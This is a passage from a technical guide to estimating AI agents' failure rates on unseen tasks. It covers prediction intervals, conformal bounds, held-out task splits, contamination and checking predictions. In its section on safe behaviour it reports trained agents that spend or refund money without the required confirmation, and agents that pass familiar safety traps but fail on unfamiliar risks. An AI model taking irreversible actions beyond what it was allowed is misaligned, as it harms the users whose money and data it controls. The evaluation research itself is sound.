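The interval narrows mostly over the first 20 tasks. Tasks after that mainly make the estimate of τ more reliable. If an evaluator could see every task's true log-odds, and those log-odds followed a bell curve, the estimate of τ would typically be off by about 21% with 12 tasks, 16% with 20 and 10% with 50. Real estimates are worse because the evaluator sees only a few runs per task. These errors are a good reason to follow the stricter advice of Mátrai and colleagues, who recommend reporting such an interval only with at least 15 to 30 studies.

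If the interval is still too wide at 40 tasks, adding another 40 is unlikely to help. The evaluator would do better to look for a feature that predicts the differences between tasks, or to run the agent on the new task itself.

### Bounds that don't assume a distribution

The prediction interval assumes a bell curve, which poorly describes an agent that always fails some tasks and never fails the rest. Exchangeability alone gives a cruder bound that holds for any distribution. If an evaluator runs k tested tasks and one new task the same number of times, and the tasks are exchangeable, then each of the k + 1 tasks is equally likely to have the most failures. The chance that the new task has more failures than every tested task is therefore 1/(k + 1), or less if ties are possible. With 19 tested tasks, the bound is 5%.

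By the same argument, the new task has at most a j/(k + 1) chance of exceeding the j-th highest count. The three highest counts in the invented suite are 9, 5 and 3, so a new task has at most a 2 in 13 chance (15%) of failing more than five times in ten runs, and at most a 3 in 13 chance (23%) of failing more than three times. Twelve tasks are too few for a bound at the 5% level.

Like the coverage of a prediction interval, the 5% is an average over repeated suites. A company with a single suite may prefer a statement about the population, such as "at most 5% of tasks would fail more often than the worst one we tested". If more than 5% would, all k tested tasks came from the remaining tasks, which make up less than 95% of the population. The chance of this is below 0.95^k, which falls under 5% at 59 tasks. This one-sided version of the tolerance interval assumes that the evaluator drew the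 tasks independently from the population.

| Number of tasks | Maximum chance that the next task exceeds the highest count | Largest share of tasks that could exceed it, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 12 | 8% | 22% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 7% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

If tasks come in families and the new task will come from a new family, the number in the first column has to be the number of families.

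The average failure rate also has a distribution-free bound. For k independent tasks with one run each, *Programmable Distributions* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which here puts the true average at most √(3.0/(2k)) above the observed one, with 95% confidence. This margin is 27 percentage points for 20 tasks and 11 points for 120. For 120 tasks at a 20% failure rate, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 6 points, nearly half as large.

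### Conformal prediction for new tasks

The argument about the highest count is a simple case of *conformal prediction*, a set of methods that use exchangeability to produce prediction ranges with guaranteed coverage, even for small samples. The basic methods assume that all observations are exchangeable, but repeated runs on the same few tasks are not. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extends conformal prediction to grouped data, such as repeated measurements on patients. One of its methods draws a single observation from each group, which makes the drawn observations exchangeable. Dunn et al. recommend repeating the draw and combining the results when guaranteed coverage is important.

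The usual guarantee holds only on average, so the predictions can still be nearly always wrong for a few kinds of task. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows that repeated measurements allow a stronger guarantee that limits how unevenly the errors can be spread across tasks. The resulting prediction ranges are wider when the underlying model fits badly. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the case in which the analyst already has a few observations from the new group, as when a firm has tried its refund task a few times before relying on the agent.

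These methods predict a single new observation, which isn't much use when that observation is one pass-or-fail run. If an agent fails 20% of runs, a 95% prediction set has to include both pass and fail. A more useful observation is a whole task's result, such as the number of failures in ten runs.

The number of failures in ten runs is still only an estimate of the task's long-run failure rate. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, address the same difficulty when predicting how a model will rank against others on a new task. They first calculate a confidence interval for the model's rank on each tested task, then sort the endpoints of these intervals and select those near the extremes. They prove that the total chance of error is at most the error rate for the individual tasks plus the error rate for the step across tasks.

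The same method works for failure rates. Suppose 19 tasks each had ten runs and no failures. The 95% upper bound on each task's failure rate is then 26%, and the chance that a new task's failure rate exceeds 26% is at most 10%. Half of that 10% comes from the choice of tasks and half from the limited number of runs. With 100 runs per task and still no failures, the bound would fall to 3%. Extra runs therefore help much more here than for the average.

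In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, their intervals stayed about the same width as the number of tasks grew, while intervals from a simpler method that used the most extreme results kept widening. An evaluator who adds tasks should likewise stop using the worst task's failure count as the bound. To keep the chance that a new task's count exceeds the bound at 5%, the evaluator should use the highest count among 19 tasks, the second highest among 39 and the fifth highest among 99.

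Guaranteed coverage takes a lot of data, however. When the researchers applied the method to 44 machine-learning models on 51 data sets, they allowed an error rate of 5% within tasks and 50% across them, so the guaranteed coverage was only 45%. The guarantee also requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Conformal methods don't assume a particular shape for the distribution, but an evaluator still has to argue that the tasks are exchangeable.

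### More tasks or more kinds of task

The formulas so far treat every new task as an independent draw from the population. But the easiest way to enlarge a suite is to write more tasks like the existing ones, and this can stop helping quite early. Hardy and colleagues measured the effect on 22 agent benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. The leaderboard data alone contain 29,923 runs by 54 models on 13 scaffolds.

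They used *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Their measure of reliability is the share of variation that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For ranking models on one benchmark with k tasks and s scaffolds, it is

reliability = M / (M + I/k + S/s + E/(ks))

M is the variance between the models' lasting abilities, I is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks grows, I/k and E/(ks) shrink toward zero but S/s stays the same, so reliability can't rise above M/(M + S/s).

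The nine leaderboard benchmarks were already close to this limit. The reliability of their model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and an infinite number of similar tasks would have added at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of the benchmarks used just two scaffolds, and a different scaffold could change the order of the models. Rankings of complete systems, which treat each model and its scaffold as a unit, were already very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994.

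Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helped much more. The projected reliability of model rankings on varied agent work rose from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, for the same total number of tasks. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, or 83% less, with a projected reliability of about 0.71. The model abilities estimated from the pooled data also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than simple average scores did, although three of those comparisons included only six or seven models.

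These results are about capability rankings, not failure rates. They also depend on which models the researchers compared, since models of similar ability are harder to rank reliably. In a separate analysis of the scores themselves, reliability was lower on all nine leaderboard benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero as the number of tasks grew. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these data can't support reliable absolute scores for models. An operator who has already chosen a model and a scaffold can ignore the scaffold term, because the evaluation is about that combination.

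The finding about breadth carries over to failure rates if task families differ. If F is the variance between families, T is the variance between tasks within a family, and there are f families of equal size, the variance of the average is F/f + T/k + W/(kn). Suppose that half of the between-task variance in the invented example lies between families, and the evaluator runs 120 tasks once each. The standard error is 4.3 points if the tasks come from 40 families and 7.8 points if they come from six. With six families, the estimate is no more precise than one from 12 unrelated tasks run ten times each.

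### Stopping a test early

An evaluator can decide the number of runs during the test instead of fixing it in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly fits a hierarchical model during a test. It stops repeating a task once the estimate for that task is precise enough, and stops the whole test once the interval for the average is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop the test if the interval is shrinking too slowly to be worth more runs.

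Pilditch tested early stopping on nine sets of results from language models, nearly all with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts, and 59% to 84% on the three sets with right-or-wrong answers. The resulting scores differed from the full test's by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. This comparison doesn't test whether the intervals are accurate, and in a simulation with moderate differences between questions, intervals labelled 94% contained the true average only about 80% of the time.

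Rare failures are the main danger for any such rule, because the interval narrows quickly when no runs fail. A rule that treated runs as independent and stopped at a width of five percentage points would have ended testing after Model B's 60 runs without a failure on the Singaporean scenarios, before any of the Korean ones. Running the tasks in random order would make such early stopping less likely. Pilditch treats random order as a condition for valid results, but evaluators have to arrange it themselves.

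The software also has a safeguard for rare successes, such as when a model very occasionally completes a dangerous task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. It makes no adjustment when the success rate is close to 100%, so evaluators looking for rare safety failures would have to score failures, rather than safe runs, as 1. The nine main tests never triggered the safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

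The stopping rule is also designed to estimate the average. Some of the nine tests stopped before every question had come up once, and the shortest used 54 attempts out of 2,000. That may be enough to estimate an average, but it gives little information about the spread. An evaluator who needs a prediction interval should set a minimum number of tasks, with at least two runs on each, and let the software stop the test only once those runs are complete.

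### Shrinking an existing suite

Teams that test agents repeatedly often want to run only part of a large suite. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks a partial test needed to show which of two agents scored higher on the full benchmark. The partial test had to cover the main groups of tasks, give the wrong answer at most 5% of the time in each direction, and leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. Meeting these requirements took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, while even 95% wasn't enough on SWE-bench Lite. These results concern scores on the full benchmark, and Huang makes no claim about future tasks.

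A popular shortcut is to keep only tasks of medium difficulty, because tasks that every agent passes or fails don't help to rank them. Ndzomga kept the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, which cut seven benchmarks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. Across several ways of choosing tasks, the best methods explained 90% of the variation in scores when predicting one left-out agent at a time, but 65% for agents on a new scaffold. Ndzomga advises against using the method to make absolute claims about capability.

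The shortcut removes the tasks that matter most for estimating failure rates. If earlier agents had failed the invented tasks at the same rates as the agent, the shortcut would keep only the tasks with three and five failures. The average failure rate would double from 20% to 40%, and the suite would lose the task that the agent failed nine times out of ten.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured this kind of error on ten agent benchmarks. The table shows results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, where each method chose 100 of the 500 tasks.

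| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Typical error in the success rate | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27 |
| In turn from categories such as code repository and text length | 1.8 points | 29 |
| Medium difficulty for other agents | 12.6 points | 40 |
| Hardest, as rated by a language model | 25.8 points | 53 |

Choosing hard tasks finds nearly twice as many failures as random sampling, which is useful for fixing an agent, but it greatly exaggerates the failure rate. Choosing by category had the best average rank across the ten benchmarks, but on a set of programming-contest problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. Taking tasks from each category in turn can give small categories too much weight, which an evaluator can correct by weighting each category by its share of the full suite.

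An evaluator who wants to estimate the failure rate and also collect many failures to study can sample tasks at random, giving hard-looking tasks a higher chance of selection. The evaluator records each task's chance and corrects for the oversampling by weighting the task's result by one divided by that chance. This correction doesn't work if the evaluator picks only the hardest-looking tasks, because the easier ones had no chance of selection.

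The errors in the table compare the smaller suite with the full one, so they leave out the error in using the full suite to estimate the failure rate on new tasks. If SWE-bench Verified were a random sample of independent tasks, the estimated failure rate for an agent that fails 27% of them would have a standard error of about 2 points with all 500 tasks and 4.4 points with a random 100. Many of its tasks come from the same few code repositories, so the uncertainty about the failure rate on tasks from a new repository is probably larger.

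## Building a held-out set of tasks

Evaluators can check a prediction about new tasks only on tasks that were not used to make it. They therefore keep a *held-out set* of tasks away from both the agent's developers and the statistical model, and run the agent on it only after writing down their predictions. Because the held-out set stands in for untested tasks, its tasks should differ from the tested ones in the same ways that deployment tasks do.

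*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises deciding what will be new when the model is used before choosing how to split the data. One of its examples is a set of brain recordings from 30 people, cut into 600 short segments. Repeating a random split of the segments many times gives a stable result, but that result only describes performance on people already in the data.

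### Why random splits are too optimistic

Suppose the 12 tasks in the invented data set come from six templates, with two tasks each, and the agent runs each task ten times. In two of the templates, neither task ever fails. In the other four, the two tasks fail 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 5 and 9 times.

The suite has twelve tasks, two from each of six templates. An evaluator who holds out one task at a time can predict its failure rate from the other task with the same template, and these predictions are off by 10 percentage points on average. If the evaluator holds out both tasks from a template, a simple prediction is the average failure rate of the other ten tasks, which is off by 22 points on average. An operator whose task comes from a seventh template should expect an error closer to 22 points than to 10.

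A random split mostly measures the easier kind of prediction. If the evaluator sets aside four of the 12 tasks at random, an average of about three will have a sibling among the remaining eight.

*GRADE* (2026) found this problem in a set of 600 coding-agent runs on only 35 tasks. With a random split of the runs, adding information about how a run unfolded seemed to raise the predictive score by 0.085. With whole tasks held out, adding it lowered the score by 0.011, a change indistinguishable from zero. Agents never solved 30 of the 35 tasks, so a model could predict the result by identifying the task, without using any information about how the run unfolded.

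*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) likewise warns that a predictor can get a high overall score by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. That ability helps estimate the failure rate on a new task only if it extends to unseen tasks.

### Ways a task can be new

The right split depends on how the deployed tasks will differ from the tested ones. The table gives examples for an agent that processes refunds.

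| What is new | Example | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Another customer and amount in the same kind of request | Some instances of each template |
| Template | A disputed partial refund, when the suite had only full refunds | Whole templates |
| Environment | The same request among another company's files and emails | Whole environments |
| Tool set | A payment system the agent has not used before | Every task that uses certain tools |
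| Risk type | A chance to publish customer data, when the suite tested only wrong payments | Every task with that risk |
| Author | Requests from the firm's own staff instead of the evaluators | Every task by certain authors |

A real job is often new in several of these ways at once. For example, a firm's refund process will usually have a new environment and new authors, even if the suite included refund tasks.

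Changing the random seed that fills in a template's details creates new instances of the same task type. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), one set of training data used the same 33 types of office task as the test, with different seeds. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't test unseen task types. To test those, they randomly split the 33 types into two groups 50 times and checked whether a measurement on one group predicted success on the other.

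The environment can matter even when the task stays the same. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events there, and each expert also picked a small set of files for every task, as benchmark designers usually do. In one condition, the agent had only one of these sets, which contained a median of nine items. In the other, it had access to everything an employee in that role could see, which was hundreds of files. Three agents completed 192 runs.

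The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the experts' files and 68.0% with the employee's full view, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). Most of the difference came from finding the evidence, which agents did for 90.4% of criteria with the experts' files and 72.8% with the full view. When they found it, they did about equally well in both conditions. Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, and by 13.3 points on one task.

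These figures measure the quality of the work, and safety failures could become more or less frequent. An agent with access to a whole company has more confidential material to leak, but it may also get lost before reaching a risky step. The effect also varied between tasks, and on one of the eight, the experts' files lowered the pass rate by 13 points. An evaluator making claims about real workplaces should therefore hold out both tasks and environments built by other people.

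### Splitting by family

Evaluators can build the held-out set in five steps:

1. Write down the claim, such as "new templates in environments we have tested".
2. Record each task's template, environment, tools, risk type and author.
3. Group the tasks into families at the level of the claim, and put each family entirely on one side of the split.
4. Choose several families to hold out, at random but with a similar mix of risk types and difficulty on both sides.
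5. Fix the split, the scoring rules and the predictions before running the held-out tasks.

A random split is still right for some claims. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) considers it appropriate when future observations will come from groups already in the data. A firm that will only process more refunds of a kind already tested can hold out random instances of that kind.

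Holding out several families matters because each provides only one observation of how well predictions transfer to a new family. With the six invented templates, an evaluator who held out only one would have found an average error between 6 and 60 percentage points, depending on which one. Even with three held-out families, an evaluator could easily miss a moderate problem. If intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 80% of the time, all three true rates would still fall inside their intervals about half the time.

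*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows both problems in sensor data from machine bearings. When overlapping stretches of a recording could appear in both the training and test sets, a model identified the bearing's condition with 99.9% accuracy. Holding out whole sections of the recording reduced this to an average of 13%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But there were only 16 sections, and some test sets lacked at least one condition. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 65% depending on the random seed, so 13% isn't a reliable estimate either.

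*Stratifying* the split, or balancing it by known features, prevents some of these accidents. *EMMA* (2026), a study of memory for groups of agents, stratified KramaBench, a benchmark with 104 tasks in six domains. The researchers divided each domain's tasks into the benchmark's easy and hard groups, sorted them by identifier and assigned every fifth one to training. This gave 28 tasks for training and 76 for evaluation. Anyone can reproduce the split, but every domain appears on both sides, so it can't support a claim about new domains.

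An evaluator who splits tasks by family can only balance the two sides approximately, because a large family has to go entirely on one side. One who wants to make claims about new risk types also can't balance by risk type, because at least one whole type has to be absent from the fitted data.

The difficulty ratings should come from experts or from other agents' results. If evaluators use the agent's own failure counts to balance difficulty between the fitted and held-out tasks, the held-out tasks will resemble the fitted ones more closely than new tasks would, and the predictions will look more accurate than they are.

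### Rotating families in a small suite

A suite with six families can't easily spare three of them. *Leave-one-family-out* rotation uses each family for both fitting and checking:

1. Remove one family, with all its tasks and runs.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on the remaining families.
3. Predict the removed family's failure rates and compare them with the observed ones.
4. Put the family back, remove the next one, and continue until every family has had its turn.

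The 22-point error for the invented templates came from this kind of rotation. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) explains why removing single observations may not suit models with structured random effects, such as hierarchical models with task families.

The second step has to include every choice the evaluator made using the data. Suppose the evaluator noticed that the two publishing tasks failed most often and added "publishes something" as a feature. If those two tasks share a template, removing it leaves ten tasks with no evidence about publishing. Keeping the feature's estimated effect from the full suite would mean using the held-out tasks' results to predict those same results.

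A statistical model may have the smallest error in the rotation partly by luck. Baygin and colleagues recommend a nested design for choosing between models. For each removed family, the evaluator runs a second rotation on the remaining families to choose a model, then uses that model to predict the removed family. With six families and three candidate models, this takes 6 × (5 × 3 + 1) = 96 fits but no new agent runs.

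Rotation has two limits. First, any two rounds use mostly the same data, so their errors aren't independent and their spread doesn't give an ordinary standard error. Second, rotation tests only the statistical model. If the developers improved the agent using all six families, no family is new to the agent, and the evaluator still needs tasks the developers have never seen.

### How agent studies split their tasks

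Most published splits of agent tasks are meant to test whether training helps on new tasks, but they also show how much the choice of split can matter.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) split WebArena's 812 web tasks by task, using 612 to collect training data and holding out the other 200, with every category on both sides. The new training method raised success on the held-out tasks by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successful runs alone. Across WebArena and a second benchmark, the results were only 0.3 to 1.3 points below those for the full task sets. This small gap may mean that the method generalises well or that the held-out tasks closely resemble the training tasks. The split can't distinguish these explanations because both sets use the same few websites.

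Other studies hold out websites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) excluded every site in the test benchmarks from training. The researchers removed tasks on sites that block agents, which reduced one benchmark from 300 tasks to 220. *WebGym* (2026) also tests agents on unseen websites, and training on fewer domains lowered their final success rate.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tests two levels of novelty. Its 381 WebArena test tasks use the same sites as the training data but have different authors. Another 330 test episodes take place on ServiceNow, an office platform absent from training.

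Splitting by task type can produce a much larger drop. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Its official held-out tasks are of the same six types as its training tasks, and the researchers consider the two sets too similar. They trained four models on only the easier types, then tested them on new tasks of both the easier and harder types.

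| Model | Success on new tasks of trained types | Success on untrained types |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6% | 23.0% |

The drop is partly due to difficulty, because the untrained task types were also harder. Before training, Ministral solved 8% of the easier tasks and none of the harder ones. But unfamiliarity mattered too. Showing the trained model two relevant examples of past attempts raised its success on the harder types from 34% to 67%, and including such examples in training as well raised it to 89%.

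Tasks labelled "out-of-distribution" aren't necessarily hard. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on ALFWorld's original environments. The model then succeeded on 81.4% of the tasks labelled in-distribution and 89.6% of those labelled out-of-distribution.

### Safe behaviour on unseen tasks

Good performance on held-out tasks doesn't show that an agent will do them safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour can be inherently harder to transfer to new tasks than the ability to complete them. They present a theorem and experiments in which a learner imitates either a safe teacher or one that ignores safety. They measure how far the learner's actions are from its teacher's on training and unseen tasks.

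The theorem is about controlling a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state, the controller's action and a disturbance. Each task is a matrix that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from the target. Each task has one controller that is best if safety doesn't matter and a different one that is best under the worst possible disturbances.

Learning to handle new tasks is harder if a small change in the task requires a large change in the controller. The *Lipschitz constant*, L, is the largest possible ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

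L(safe) ≥ α³ / [a(2 + 4b²r)] × L(unsafe)

Here, *a* measures how strongly the current state carries over to the next, *b* measures how strongly actions affect the system, and *r* is larger when actions are penalized less. The factor *α* is between 0 and 1, and is 1 if all three effects are strongest in the same direction. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3, *r* = 1 and *α* = 1, the safe controller's constant is at least 4.2 times the other controller's.

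The proof requires several technical conditions, including that the system is sufficiently stable. The multiplier has no upper limit, but it can be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder to transfer. In simulations, the estimated ratio was consistently above 1, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

The experiments covered a linear system of this kind, a simulated quadcopter, and a language-model agent that handles customer records. In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network learned to fly to 40 target positions, and the researchers tested it on four others. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another withstood pushes of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight.

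In the customer-records experiment, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 imitated a GPT-5.2 that had or had not received safety rules. The rules included notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. The three settings use different error scales, so errors can be compared only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
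|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The two kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe kind was much harder to imitate on unseen tasks. For customer records, the error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the other.

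These results come only from imitation learning, and the only language model that did the learning was very small. Larger models, or models trained by trial and error, might transfer safe behaviour better. The experiments also used only four test targets, and the researchers adjusted the teachers' learning rate using the same four, so the targets weren't completely held out. Imitation error isn't a failure rate, because an agent can depart from its teacher's actions without causing harm. The experiments are a good reason to measure safety separately on held-out tasks, but they don't show how much to adjust a failure rate.

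Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, counted actual violations. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on nine kinds of office task in which the agent must ask before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. They tested it at three levels of novelty.

| Test set | Tasks | Success before training | Success after training |
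|---|---|---|---|
| New instances of the trained kinds | 498 | 53% | 99% |
| Trained kinds plus eight new kinds, with extra tools | 775 | 52% | 82% |
| Online shop with entirely new tools | 547 | 74% | 83% |

The 82% combines very different results for trained and new kinds of tasks. Average success rose from 46% to 99% on the trained kinds, but only from 57% to 60% on the new ones. An evaluator who mixes familiar and new families in one held-out set should report their results separately.

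The habit of asking before irreversible actions transferred even less well. On new instances of the trained kinds of task, the original model took 94 such actions without asking, and one trained version took none. In the shop, the original model took 7, the same trained version took 37, and a version trained on cleaner data took 24. The trained versions completed more of the shop tasks than the original model but were more likely to spend or refund money without asking.

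If an evaluator had tested the trained agent only on the 498 office tasks and treated them as independent, they would have concluded with 95% confidence that the agent takes an unconfirmed action on fewer than 0.6% of tasks. In the shop, the agent took about 7 such actions per 100 tasks.

### Secrecy, reuse and renewal

A held-out set stops being useful if developers can improve the agent on its tasks. Only the people who write, run and grade the tasks need to see them. The people who make the statistical predictions need each task's relevant features but not its results. Developers can receive the overall failure rate, and can read the transcripts once the evaluators have finished with the set.

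Leaks can easily happen by accident. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about business data. Before the final test, the researchers discovered that five phrases in the agent's hand-written list of synonyms appeared in none of the development or validation questions but matched 16 test questions, which were all the ambiguous questions in the test. They removed the phrases, disclosed the problem and added an automatic check for similar ones. Even without the leak, the 16 questions would have been weak evidence about ambiguous questions in general, because they came from only two template families.

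Reusing a held-out set also leaks information, even if no developer reads a task. Suppose developers try ten versions of an agent on the 12 invented tasks, and every version has the same true failure rates, with an average of 20%. The lowest of the ten observed averages would typically be about 16%, just from chance differences between runs. If the versions do differ, the developers may also pick one that happens to suit these particular tasks.

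Once a result on the held-out set has influenced which version of an agent the developers choose, the set is no longer held out for that agent. Evaluators should log every use of the set, move the old tasks into the development suite, and test the chosen version on new task families.

*Contamination* occurs when test tasks, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model on three copies of six benchmarks, along with ordinary training data. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on a similar amount of clean data. The benchmarks tested capability, but a model could learn the right behaviour on particular safety tasks in the same way.

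Contamination can lower the average failure rate in a safety evaluation and also make the prediction interval too narrow. Suppose the agent learns to pass the invented task it used to fail nine times out of ten, but otherwise stays the same. The average failure rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the estimated standard deviation between tasks falls from 25 percentage points to 12. The evaluator would predict a lower and narrower range of failure rates for new tasks, although the agent is just as likely to fail them as before.

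Contamination is hard to detect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes exposure to exact test items, paraphrases, solution templates and public discussion of the test, and notes that no detector can guarantee that a test will stay clean. *CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the published wording of a question with its accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer and reasoning. It also uses questions that were never public to estimate how much rewording alone affects accuracy. Evaluators could similarly rewrite a safety task and see whether the agent fails more often. But an agent that has learned to recognise the type of trap may pass both versions and still fail on an unfamiliar risk.

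New tasks reduce the problem, and generating them is now cheap. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could guess hidden parts of multiple-choice questions. Correct guesses are a sign that a model has seen the questions before, and the models made far fewer of them on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,040 agent environments in 24 categories for about $80 in model fees. Its software checks that each task is solvable, consistent and true to the request.

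A thousand generated tasks may count as only one family when tasks are grouped by author, because they share a generator and its assumptions about what can go wrong. In *ClawEnvKit*, agents' scores on the full set and on a 104-task version differed by less than 2%, but both versions came from the same generator and simulated services, so this agreement doesn't show that the scores would hold for tasks written by people.

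The software can also target an agent's current weaknesses, which is useful for training, but doing this in a held-out set would exaggerate the failure rate. A modified version of an old task is closely related to the original, so both belong on the same side of the split. Huang and colleagues vary ALFWorld tasks by, for example, hiding a mug in a drawer instead of leaving it in view.

Evaluators who use generated tasks should finalize the instructions to the generator before seeing any results and include some task families written by people who had no part in the original suite.

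## Checking predictions against unseen tasks and real use

Evaluators can test their predictions for new tasks against a held-out set, but most held-out sets are too small to provide strong evidence. Even if the predictions match the results perfectly, the agent may behave differently in real use.

### Predicting counts and scoring the predictions

The evaluator first freezes the statistical model, including its priors and features, and writes down a prediction for each held-out task. The prediction should cover the number of failures in the planned runs as well as the task's failure rate. If the evaluator predicts a rate between 5% and 15% and the true rate is 10%, the agent will fail exactly once in ten runs only 39% of the time. Otherwise the observed rate will be 0% or at least 20%, which is outside the predicted range even though the prediction was correct.

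A prediction for the count includes this extra noise. The beta-binomial fit to the invented data gives a new task a 46% chance of no failures in ten runs, a 15% chance of one, and so on, with a 1.5% chance of ten. Counts from 0 to 8 have a total probability of 96%, so the 95% prediction interval is 0 to 8 failures.

After the runs, the evaluator records the *coverage*, the share of held-out tasks whose failure counts fell inside their predicted intervals. Coverage means little without the width of the intervals, since an interval of 0 to 10 failures is always right. The *log score* avoids this problem. It is the logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to the observed count, so a score closer to zero is better. The table compares the beta-binomial fit with a model that gives every task the same 20% failure rate. Log scores are in brackets.

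| Failures in ten runs of a new task | Beta-binomial fit | Same 20% rate on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% (−0.8) | 11% (−2.2) |
| 2 | 9% (−2.4) | 30% (−1.2) |
| 9 | 2% (−3.9) | 0.0004% (−12.4) |

The second model does better on tasks near the average, but it loses more on a single task with nine failures than it gains on seven tasks with two failures each.

A log score is useful only when compared with another, so the evaluator also needs a simple baseline, such as the previous version's failure rate. If an elaborate model can't beat that baseline on new tasks, there is little reason to use it.

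### How little ten tasks can prove

If the intervals really have 95% coverage, all ten held-out counts will fall inside them 60% of the time. If the true coverage is only 80%, this will still happen 11% of the time, so ten out of ten is only mildly encouraging. Exactly one miss isn't alarming, because it happens 32% of the time even when the true coverage is 95%.

Forty held-out tasks are much more informative. An evaluator who rejects the model after five or more misses would reject a model with 80% true coverage about 92% of the time, and would wrongly reject one with 95% coverage about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, rather than several coming from the same family.

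Wide intervals make the check even weaker. If the prediction is 0 to 8 failures, only a task with 9 or 10 failures counts as a miss. If the share of such tasks tripled from 3.6% to 11%, there would still be no misses among ten held-out tasks about 31% of the time.

Evaluators can learn more from the same tasks by using the whole predicted distribution. The beta-binomial fit gives a new task a 40% chance of two or more failures. Suppose eight of the ten held-out tasks had two or more. Every count might still be inside its interval, but if the predictions were right, eight or more such tasks would occur only about 1% of the time.

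### What the misses suggest

If most of the missed counts fall above their intervals, the held-out tasks are probably riskier than the suite, so the two come from different populations. A larger tau would make the intervals cover more of the counts, but they would still be centred in the wrong place. Looking for what changed, such as the mix of tasks, the agent's version or the judge, is better. Misses both above and below the intervals suggest that tau is too small or that a bell curve is the wrong shape.

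When the misses are concentrated in one task family, the model usually lacks either a level for families or a feature that distinguishes this one. If the held-out set is small, it can also include an unusual family by chance.

Sometimes every observed failure count falls inside its predicted interval, but the intervals are too wide to help with the decision. The statistical model may be fine in that case, and the intervals may be wide because the suite is small or the tasks differ greatly. Any revised model needs to be checked on new tasks.

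### OpenAI's simulated deployments

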